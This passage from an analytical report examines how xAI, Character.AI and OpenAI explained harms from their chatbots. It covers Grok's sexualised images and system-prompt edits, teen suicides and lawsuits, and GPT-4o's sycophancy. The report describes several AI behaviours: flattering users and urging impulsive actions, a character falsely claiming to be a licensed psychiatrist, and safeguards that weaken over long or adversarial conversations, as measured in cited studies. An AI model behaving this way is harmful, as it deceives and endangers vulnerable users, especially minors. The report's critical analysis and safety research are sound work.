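X's safety team issued the first statement clearly written by a person on Saturday 3 January, after nearly a week of criticism. It blamed the users who had prompted Grok to make illegal material and warned them of suspension and legal consequences. It did not apologise for what Grok could do or announce a fix, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.) X later declined the outlet's request for comment.

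On 14 January Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." He said Grok made images only at users' request and would refuse anything illegal, but that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes do "something unexpected", in which case "we fix the bug immediately". TechRadar, which printed the statement, thought he was answering a charge nobody had made, since the complaints were mostly about images of people in bikinis and underwear. According to Condia's *I’m Not Aware*, California's attorney general opened an investigation a few hours later.

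Musk's talk of hacking is a jailbreak explanation, a blunter version of Microsoft's claim that users had provoked Sydney. It fits the facts badly, because users needed only a photograph and a few plain words. xAI's remedies also suggest that an ordinary feature was doing what people asked. On 9 January it limited image editing to paying users, and a company that had found a hack would not normally respond by charging for the feature. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people on 14 January, the day of Musk's statement.

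Musk had also seen the trend himself. He had reposted generated images of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. The reposts do not show that he knew about images of children, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that undressing people was an unexpected result of hacking.

#### How many images Grok made

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It used an AI tool to classify a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. The tool marked 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, and CCDH applied that share to the total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.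 *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports a separate estimate of 1.8 million or more. This estimate is lower partly because it counts only images of women and covers nine days instead of eleven.

The estimate of 23,000 images of children is less certain than the total. It corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so chance could shift it by about a fifth in either direction, even with a random sample and a perfect classifier. The CCDH also counted swimwear and underwear as sexualised, and it did not separate edited photographs of real people from scenes Grok invented. Nobody has confirmed how many of the images were illegal.

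Musk's "literally zero" referred to naked minors. The CCDH's estimate of 23,000 images includes children in revealing clothes or sexual poses, so it doesn't disprove his claim, but he chose a much narrower category than the one people were complaining about.

The January restrictions did not end the problem. In February, Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised images of people when the user explicitly said the subject had not consented, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American politician on Grok's website, and guides to bypassing the limits were circulating openly (Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026)).

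### Testing the rogue-employee explanation

xAI's accounts of February and May rest on its own word. It gave no name, job title or access log for either change, and no outsider investigated. In May it did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget noticed. It did not even say plainly that an employee was responsible, although its promise to stop "xAI employees" from making unreviewed edits implied as much. There is a good reason to keep a name private, since the person might have faced harassment from thousands of strangers. But xAI could have protected the person and still disclosed whether they were a junior engineer or an executive, and whether anyone had told them to do it.

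"Rogue" was largely the press's word, and it does not fit the February account very well. Babuschkin described an employee who was trying to help and did not ask first. If the employee thought hiding criticism of the owner would help, they may have misunderstood the company, as Babuschkin claimed, or understood it correctly.

If xAI's explanation was entirely true on both occasions, a single person could rewrite the instructions behind a chatbot that posts publicly to millions of people, even at 3:15 in the morning. In February, by Babuschkin's account, the person who did so needed nobody's confirmation. By May xAI had a review process, but someone got round it. xAI did not explain how, which matters because a senior person with permission to skip review is a different problem from a junior one who found a gap. Either way, the company's controls failed, and xAI would share the blame with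 the person who made the change, much as Benoit argued that Exxon shared it with the captain it had hired.

xAI had less excuse the second time. Companies often edit system prompts to patch problems after release. Platformer mentions one reviewer who found many such "hotfixes" in the 17,000-word prompt of Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. A company that works this way needs a dependable check on who can make an edit, and xAI had received a public warning in February. It had also just missed its own deadline for publishing a finished safety framework.

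The new checks did not prevent the July failure. A rule against employees editing the prompt without review would not necessarily catch a program that restored old instructions, so xAI may have kept its promise without fixing the larger weakness. The monitoring team's response looks worse. The July update ran for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific time, and xAI said it had noticed the bad replies that morning, at least three hours before it switched the bot off.

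In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress asked which checks xAI had put in place after May and whether its testing before the May and July updates had shown any sign of trouble. These were the right questions because an outsider could not answer them by reading a prompt on GitHub.

### What the published prompts let outsiders check

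xAI deserves credit for publishing its prompts. When reporters looked at the major AI companies for *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* in May 2025, it and Anthropic were among the few that did so. Microsoft, by contrast, had told Bing to keep the name Sydney secret. Readable prompts exposed the February instruction within days, and without them Babuschkin might never have had to explain it.

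In January 2026, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* reported that the safety rules on xAI's GitHub page had not been updated for two months. The rules strictly prohibited help with the sexual exploitation of children, but they also told Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women, and not to treat the word "girl" as proof that a person was underage. So while Musk was blaming hackers, critics could read an xAI instruction that made refusals less likely, which is more specific evidence than most companies have given them.

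The July episode, however, exposed the most serious limit of publishing prompts, which is that the published record can be incomplete. In its apology, xAI quoted one of the instructions it blamed, which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison could not find that line in the history of the published prompts (Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). xAI had promised to show the public every change, but Grok had been running on text the public had never seen. Willison did not accuse xAI of hiding it. xAI was updating the page by hand, and he recommended a system that would publish each new prompt automatically when it went live.

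A prompt is also only one way to steer a chatbot, so outsiders can't tell from the prompt alone whether a change in its answers was deliberate. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed since it removed the February instruction. The Decoder suspected that xAI was using further training or some other control, and when someone asked Babuschkin for more openness about such methods, he replied "Good point". In May, AFP quoted a recent Grok reply that the evidence "leans toward Musk" as the biggest spreader of disinformation on X, so the change may not have lasted, or may not have been deliberate.

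No published prompt identifies who wrote or requested it. The repository helps outsiders test claims about what xAI told Grok to do, as long as xAI keeps it up to date. But the public has no way to check the rogue-employee explanation, which is a claim about who acted and with whose approval.

### Whether Grok's outputs followed Musk's views

Many critics instead attributed Grok's failures to what its owner wanted. The February instruction clearly fits this explanation, since it protected Musk and his political ally from criticism. The sequence of events in May is suggestive. The day before the "white genocide" replies, Musk shared a post claiming that rows of white crosses beside a South African road each stood for a murdered white farmer, and added "So many crosses". Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it answered that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. Gizmodo's *Elon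 Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reports this sequence and adds that in 2023 Musk had demanded changes to X's algorithm after a post by President Biden got more views than his own.

Gizmodo also conceded that "we don't have proof" of Musk's involvement. It suggested that workers might have seen Grok correct their boss and tried to bias it in his favour. Musk was travelling in the Middle East, where it was early afternoon at the time of the edit, so the timing doesn't show whether he was involved.

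There is evidence that Musk did not closely control Grok. Its answers often contradicted him, including on immigration and transgender issues, as Platformer acknowledged. Fortune got an answer from Grok that Musk "amplifies disinformation" in the same week that Babuschkin was explaining the instruction to ignore such claims. The May edit was so clumsy that it embarrassed Musk and drew attention to the correction he might have wanted to hide. But this is weak evidence of Musk's innocence, because someone in a hurry could have made a clumsy edit on anyone's behalf, including his.

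In a July post, Musk said he had spent hours on the system prompt himself, which weakens any suggestion that he stayed out of such matters. This doesn't contradict Babuschkin, who was speaking only about February, but it shows that xAI's owner could and did work on the instructions that the company said an unauthorised person had changed in May.

In February and May, somebody inside xAI most likely pushed Grok towards Musk's opinions, but it is unclear whether he asked for it. An employee could have guessed what he wanted and acted without an order, so an edit could be formally unauthorised and still match his preferences. The July replies are harder to explain this way. An instruction to offend the "politically correct" matches Musk's taste in chatbots, but he complained publicly about the result, writing that it was hard to avoid both "woke" answers and MechaHitler. For the images, the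 relevant preference is commercial, since xAI had marketed a "spicy" mode and Musk had sold Grok as having fewer restrictions than its rivals.

### Regulators and courts up to December 2026

No regulator or court had ruled on xAI's explanations by early December 2026. The sexual images drew far more official action than the political episodes, and many of the officials' questions were about what xAI had done before the failure.

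In the first days of January, a European Commission spokesman said of the images, "This is not spicy. This is illegal," and the Paris prosecutor widened an existing investigation of X to cover them (Fortune, 2026). Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. The Commission also opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It had not reached a decision when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* reviewed the case on 3 December (Vergnolle, 2026).

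Vergnolle, who has studied X's compliance, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, although Grok was built into the platform. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites press accounts, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That team may not be the same as the round-the-clock monitors promised in May, but two or three people is very few for a chatbot with tens of millions of users. She concludes that xAI removed Grok's guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, which is a harsher conclusion than her evidence strictly requires.

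Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X in January. By 14 October it had finished gathering evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how moderators responded, and was deciding whether X had broken its duties under the Online Safety Act. If Ofcom finds grounds for a breach, it must publish a provisional view and let X reply before making a final decision, which may take some time. Ofcom had already found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to keep behind an age check, and X fixed this. xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, had meanwhile barred British users from making or viewing pornography with the separate Grok app, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

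In November, Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue over the images. They sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns xAI and X, alleging that it had inadequate safeguards and misled consumers about safety. Virginia also alleges that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children identified by the CCDH were still on X at least a week later, Tom's Guide reports. If that is right, it undermines Musk's claim that the company fixes such bugs immediately. SpaceX was more cautious with investors than Musk had been with the public. In a filing ahead of its stock market listing, it put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, Clubic reported. Companies disclose risks to protect themselves, so the figure is not an admission of wrongdoing.

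Women whose photographs Grok altered are pursuing a proposed class action in California. xAI tried to make them reveal their names, but in July a federal judge found their fear of retaliation reasonable and let them stay anonymous (Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In September, a judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Konnath (2026), in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

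xAI has had more success against Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who sued in New York over sexually explicit images of her. The company sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service did not allow her to bring the case in New York. In October a Texas judge declined to dismiss xAI's suit, as Clough (2026), in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*, reports. That decision concerns where St. Clair may sue, and leaves open whether Grok made the images or who is responsible for them.

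## Character.AI on harm to teenage users

Character.AI has had to explain itself mainly to parents and judges. The California start-up runs an app where people create and talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities, historical figures or fictional characters. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded it in 2021, according to The American Bazaar.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. In the lawsuit, which never reached a jury, she alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*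 (2026), she also alleged that the company neither told her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

Over the next two years the company offered condolences, said that the user had written some of the worst messages himself, invoked the First Amendment, closed its main feature to minors, settled with the family and filed for bankruptcy.

### The first response

On 23 October 2024 the company posted on X that it was "heartbroken by the tragic loss of one of our users" and linked to a list of safety features. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line when the software detects certain keywords and better detection of inappropriate content, especially for users under 18. The company also promised a clearer notice that its chatbots are not people, and an alert after an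 hour of chatting.

In Benoit's terms this was corrective action without an apology, since a condolence expresses sympathy but accepts no responsibility. The list did address some of Garcia's complaints. She said the app had offered her son no help, and the company was now advertising a pop-up that would do so. The company did not explain why a service open to 13-year-olds had lacked such a pop-up.

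Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, also told reporters that the company had internally investigated the sexual messages. He said that in a number of instances the user had rewritten a character's replies to make them explicit, and that the most graphic replies were therefore the user's own work. Like the jailbreak explanation, this attributes the bad output to the user, but it describes editing text rather than tricking a model.

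The claim is plausible, since the app let users edit what a character had written. An edit could also have influenced later replies, because the model would have processed the edited text as its own earlier output. But Character.AI built the editing tool and made it available to 14-year-olds. The company also held the logs that would show who wrote what, and it did not publish an analysis that outsiders could check. Even if Ruoti was right about every explicit message, he addressed only part of Garcia's complaint, which also concerned her son's attachment to the chatbot and how it responded when he talked about suicide.

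### The notice on the screen

Character.AI's chat window displayed a reminder that everything characters say is made up, and the company strengthened the wording after Garcia sued. Its executives treated this notice as a safeguard. Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in June 2025, told Wired that August that his six-year-old daughter loved the app. He said the app "very clearly noted" that the chats were role-play and entertainment, "so you will never start going deep into that conversation". He added that a chatbot was "very rarely" a true replacement for a person. Harrison Dupré's *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* compares these remarks with the company's change of policy two months later.

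Anand's argument holds only if people do not become attached to things they know are fictional. Garcia's lawsuit described a boy who had fallen in love with a character from a television series, and he presumably knew she was fictional. A notice might correct a user's false belief about what the chatbot is, but it does much less for a lonely user who already understands that.

The characters could also contradict the general notice with specific claims. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Pennsylvania sued in May 2026 because one character had allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in the state and supplied a fake licence number.

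### The free-speech defence

In January 2025 Character.AI asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss Garcia's case. A motion to dismiss argues that a lawsuit must fail even if its factual claims are true, so the company did not have to say what had gone wrong. The company argued that the First Amendment protects media and technology companies from liability for allegedly harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led to a suicide. It compared the case to older, unsuccessful lawsuits in which families had blamed a song or a game for a death. It said the only new element was that some of the speech came from AI.

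Character.AI based its argument partly on its users' rights. American law protects people's right to receive speech as well as to produce it, so the company did not have to claim that a chatbot has rights. This was the strongest part of its motion, because millions of people used the app for stories and role-play, and a ruling that made the company liable for upsetting dialogue might have led it to restrict what adults could read.

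The comparison with songs is weaker. A songwriter chooses the words that every listener hears, but nobody at Character.AI chose the words Sewell read, which the chatbot generated in reply to what he had just typed. A singer also cannot know that a listener has mentioned suicide, while Character.AI's pop-up showed that software could detect it.

Judge Anne Conway rejected most of the motion on 21 May 2025. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She let the product liability claims continue where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She left open whether chatbot output could ever be protected speech, and the company could have raised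 the argument again later with more evidence.

In its motion, Character.AI argued that the law should not hold it responsible for its chatbots' output because that output was expression, while it was telling users that it could make the chatbots safer with filters, warnings and a separate model for teenagers. These positions are in tension but don't contradict each other, since a publisher may edit its books carefully and still object to being sued over them. But only the company's public statements implied that it had a duty to the children using the app.

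### Google's distance from the app

Google argued that it was the wrong defendant. Its spokesman, José Castañeda, said that Google and Character.AI were entirely separate and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app. This denial shifted blame, but it accurately described who owned and ran the app.

It left out that Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on conversational AI at Google before they founded Character.AI, and that in August 2024 Google licensed the start-up's technology and hired both men back. Garcia argued that Google had contributed to the product and knew its dangers. Conway let the claims against Google go forward, which means only that they were plausible enough to investigate. Google later joined the settlement, so no court decided how much responsibility follows from training the founders, supplying technology and rehiring them.

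### What Character.AI took from its terms of service

The free-speech motion did not depend on Character.AI's terms of service. The arguments about its contract come from a different family's case. On 16 September 2025 a mother who called herself Jane Doe told a Senate subcommittee about her autistic son. In her written testimony, which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) published, she described his paranoia, daily panic attacks and self-harm. She said she later found that Character.AI's chatbots had exposed him to sexual exploitation for months.

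*After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration* reports Doe's allegation that Character.AI forced her into arbitration, a private process without a jury, when she sued. She said the company relied on a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that limited its liability to $100. Character.AI denied that it had offered her $100 or argued that its liability was limited to that amount. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because a company can enforce a contract's arbitration clause without yet invoking its liability cap.

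An arbitration clause determines who hears a complaint and a liability cap limits how much the winner can collect, but neither explains why a chatbot behaved as it did. xAI similarly argued that its terms dictated where Ashley St. Clair could sue. American law generally allows minors to back out of contracts, so a company may not be able to enforce terms that a teenager clicked to accept.

Character.AI could not use its age rules against Garcia's claim, because the minimum age for an account was 13, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*, and her son was 14. The rules could have given the company a stronger argument against a child who had lied about being old enough. Character.AI is not known to have argued in any case that a child caused the harm by breaking its terms, an argument OpenAI later made in the Raine case.

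### Ending open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI first tried to make its chatbots safer for teenagers without ending their access. Within a few months of Garcia's lawsuit, it introduced a separate model for users under 18, designed to avoid romantic or suggestive exchanges, and announced parental controls to help manage their time on the site. More families still sued, and in September 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center filed three further cases in Colorado and New York, including one on behalf of the parents of Juliana Peralta, who had died. The law firm's founder claimed in its *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2025* that the developers had "knowingly designed chatbots to mimic human relationships".

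On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end "open-ended" chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would limit minors to two hours a day and later lower that limit, and it would introduce age checks, Fortune (2025) reported. The initial limit matched the average time that active users spent with the chatbots each day, according to a figure published a year later in CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

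Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators about what teenagers might see, and about how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). It called the change the right thing to do "given the questions that have been raised". Harrison Dupré noted that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research. In an interview, Anand denied that specific safety concerns had prompted the decision. He mentioned OpenAI's recent acknowledgement that long conversations can become unpredictable, but did not say that this applied to his own company's product.

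This wording presents Character.AI as responding responsibly to questions other people are asking about AI chat in general. The company acknowledges the questions and treats them as serious enough to justify losing about a tenth of its 20 million users, but it does not say whether the answer to any of them is yes.

The company may still have conceded more than it intended with the phrase about content controls. If open-ended chat could harm a teenager even when every filter worked, then the previous year's filters, pop-ups and teen model could not have been enough, and the problem lay in the product's basic design. The families' lawyers had been arguing something close to this.

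Companies have a legal reason to fix a product without admitting fault. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective or that the company was negligent, because allowing this would discourage companies from making improvements. That rule would not have protected a written admission. Character.AI could make a drastic change at fairly low legal risk as long as it did not say that the old product had been unsafe. Its silence about fault is therefore weak evidence of what its managers believed.

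In a complaint filed in January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General called the new policy "not a complete ban" because minors could still use other features, including Stories. The complaint also said the app lacked parental controls, although the company had announced some a year earlier. Kentucky may have meant controls over what children see, since the controls TechRadar described were for managing time.

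### The settlements

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by five families, including Garcia's, in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not disclose the terms. In October, CNA still described the agreements as preliminary.

The settlements meant that after January no trial in these cases would decide whether the chatbots had contributed to the children's deaths and injuries, whether Sewell had written the explicit replies, or whether Google shared the blame. They also left the free-speech question open. Other judges can read Conway's order, but it came from one trial court at an early stage, and no appeals court has reviewed it.

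The families may have had good reasons to settle. A trial would have been long, they could have lost, and their children's private messages would have become evidence. But the public lost its best chance to see the company's internal documents and hear its employees questioned under oath. Because the terms are secret, outsiders also cannot use the size of the payments to guess how worried the defendants were.

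The states had no agreement with Character.AI, and Kentucky sued the company on 8 January, accusing it of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first state lawsuit over chatbot harm.

### Bankruptcy and the states' claim of knowledge

On 12 October 2026 the app's owner, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in a Delaware court. It wanted to sell itself under court supervision, and said it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

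The company was more specific in court. According to CNA, it attributed the bankruptcy to legal expenses and the high price of computing power and AI talent, and said it had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* summarises the explanation as high development costs. These reasons are compatible, but the reports do not show whether the lawsuits or the computing bills contributed more to the losses. The word "headwinds" conveniently makes the lawsuits and investigations sound like outside conditions, when they were responses to what the company's product had allegedly done. A company looking for a buyer also has an interest in presenting its troubles as financial.

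Two days later, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia told the bankruptcy court that the company had marketed its app to children and adults "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to their notice as quoted in National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*. Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) lists some of the alleged conduct: chatbots posed as adults and licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexualised and violent material, and encouraged children to take illegal drugs and commit crimes.

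The allegation that the company knew is serious because it would mean the harm came from a choice rather than an unforeseen failure. The notice does not prove the allegation, and no judge has ruled on it. The attorneys general filed the notice to reserve their rights and influence the sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says more cautiously that the states' investigation had identified "potential" violations. The states were also negotiating a settlement with the company at the time, which gave them a reason to state their case strongly.

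By October 2024, the company knew from Garcia's lawsuit what she believed its chatbots had done to her son. It added safeguards but kept open-ended chat available to teenagers for another 13 months. It is less clear whether it knew enough to act before Sewell's death. Internal records would be the best evidence, and some may exist. In November, a larger group of 42 attorneys general said the assets for sale included risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. They also said bidders had received information about its safety failures that the court had not, according to International Business Times UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. The risk scores suggest that the company could identify some users as vulnerable or dangerous, but the report does not give the date it started doing so.

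The same attorneys general objected to the sale of chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* reports that the company replied that the buyer was acquiring a working platform and that the sale would not include accounts or data of users under 18.

On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the consumer platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology. Colin Adams, by then the chief executive, said that the community's safety had "remained a priority" and that the new owner was committed to the same standards. The attorneys general had pointed out that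 the buyer's contract named no parent company or investors, and that the proposed agreement did not require the buyer to honour the existing privacy commitments. Illinois had also warned that a purchaser could reverse the limits on minors, which the company had adopted voluntarily.

The sale could make it harder to get a fuller explanation. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, which would leave the old complaints with the bankrupt company rather than the new owner. Many of the people who could answer questions have also left. The founders went back to Google, Anand became Disney's chief technology officer, and Disney had hired most of the remaining staff by the autumn. A court can still order any of them to testify, but only if someone keeps a case going long enough.

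The judge had not approved either sale by 3 December. That day, the attorneys general and a court-appointed privacy watchdog asked to delay the following week's hearing by seven days (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

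## OpenAI's public statements on users in distress

In August 2025, OpenAI publicly said that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on. This was its second detailed admission of the year, after one about flattery. Character.AI never conceded as much about its own chatbots, but when it closed open-ended chat to minors in October 2025, its chief executive mentioned OpenAI's recent acknowledgement that long conversations can become unpredictable.

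### The flattery update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call pleasing users in this way sycophancy. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

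OpenAI wrote "We fell short" in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and argued that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. Willison (2025) found that post "relatively thin". He much preferred OpenAI's second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which reminded him of the post-mortems engineers write after a service goes down.

In its second post, on 2 May, OpenAI described how it uses reward signals to train its models. The model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several signals (correctness, safety, whether users like them), and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

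Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 8 on the original signals and 4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 7.2 to 5.8, but if it counts for half, the flattering reply scores higher, 7 to 6. OpenAI initially assessed that its changes had together caused this kind of shift by weakening the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

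OpenAI also explained why it had not caught the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

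OpenAI's post about the update is one of the few statements in this history that describe a choice people made and call it a mistake. The admission was fairly easy to make, since the update had been live for only a few days and the post described no injured user. But OpenAI also wrote that an overly agreeable chatbot could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, and that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. After that, the company could not plausibly claim to have overlooked the danger.

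### The post of 26 August 2025

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same day, referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming any.

Most of the post describes safeguards and plans, but OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. For instance, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but much later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

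OpenAI admitted two other faults, neither of which requires a long conversation. Its classifiers, separate programs that score text for danger, sometimes rated a message as less serious than it was and failed to block it. ChatGPT might also play along with someone who felt invincible after two nights without sleep, which would reinforce the belief.

OpenAI gave reporters a shorter explanation. Its statement, quoted in The Shortcut's *OpenAI is being sued for wrongful death* (2025), said the safeguards "work best in common, short exchanges" and can become less reliable in long ones, but did not mention the classifiers. Semafor's *A new lawsuit against OpenAI could challenge rule protecting online content* (2025) quoted the same explanation. People who read only these articles would have learned about the fault that depends on how they use ChatGPT, but not about the classifiers' errors.

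### How safeguards weaken in a long conversation

The model's weights stay the same throughout a chat, but the text it reads before each reply changes. The training therefore does not wear off, though the word "degrade" may suggest that it does.

At the start of a conversation, the text the model reads resembles the short examples that companies mostly use for safety training. Suppose the system prompt is 1,000 words long and each message has 50. The prompt makes up about 95% of the text after the first message and about 2% after 1,000 messages. By then, the rest records one relationship, with its own habits and shared assumptions. These shares do not measure influence, because a model can give some parts of the text more weight than others. But the company's instructions and the model's training now have to compete with a lot of evidence about how this conversation usually goes.

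The chatbot's own replies add to that evidence. This seems to have happened when Bing's chatbot kept declaring its love for Kevin Roose. If ChatGPT agreed last week that a user's family did not understand him, another sympathetic reply now fits the conversation better than a sudden objection.

A filter can also fail because it checks too little of a conversation at once. If it scores each message separately, it will pass a question that looks harmless by itself but would alarm anyone who had read the previous day's messages. OpenAI did not say in August how much of a conversation its classifiers could process.

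Long conversations would produce more failures even if safeguards did not weaken. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe, however long the chat has lasted, a person has about a 1% chance of seeing at least one unsafe reply in ten replies and a 63% chance in 1,000. To show that safeguards weaken during a conversation, researchers have to compare the failure rates of early and late replies.

### What researchers measured in 2025 and 2026

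Salmani and Lewis (2026) made this comparison in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested three models with public weights, including one from OpenAI, on a request for specialised medical advice and a request about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept asking after a refusal, and a separate classifier judged every reply. They ran 2,500 long conversations for each model and request. For shorter conversations, they explored every branch of a tree of possible replies.

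Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of 51st replies. On the medical request, the share of safe replies from OpenAI's model fell from 90% to 46% and then to 28%. Replies kept getting worse even though the simulated users' messages generally became milder, which suggests that the accumulated conversation history contributed to the decline. The experiment is limited because these models are much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT, the user was deliberately hostile, and nobody checked the classifier's labels by hand.

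Much of the decline in safety came early, starting around the second reply, and other experiments also found problems well before conversations grew long. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had three commercial chatbots talk to 50 simulated psychiatric patients for up to 20 turns. Conversations that went wrong did so after an average of 9.21 turns when the patients followed a fixed script, and 4.64 when they adapted to the chatbot's replies. The most common breach was a promise that everything would certainly be fine. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) found a related weakness in ordinary tasks such as programming. Fifteen models averaged about 90% when they received all the instructions at once and 65% when the instructions arrived in pieces, and performance fell even with only two pieces. The models guessed too soon and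 then relied on their own wrong guesses.

The subject of a conversation matters as well as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked one model's internal activity over 100 conversations in each of four areas. In coding and writing, the model stayed close to its usual helpful-assistant persona. In conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI, it drifted far from that persona, although nobody was trying to jailbreak it. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusional language increased steadily in one set of simulated conversations but stayed flat or declined in a control set. If length alone caused the increase, it should have appeared in the control set too.

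Because simulated patients may not behave like real ones, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the transcripts of 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers replayed extracts of up to 20 messages to newer models and judged the replies. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the tested model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. The rate rose to 41.1% when the researchers added the 350 messages before the extract. A further analysis suggested that the increase was not simply because the added messages contained more bad replies to imitate.

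This is good evidence for OpenAI's explanation, but it also shows that the explanation leaves out a lot. Nearly three-quarters of the failure rate was already present when the model saw at most 20 messages. The researchers chose extracts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so the figures are little guide to ordinary use. The automated judge also agreed with human reviewers only 78% of the time.

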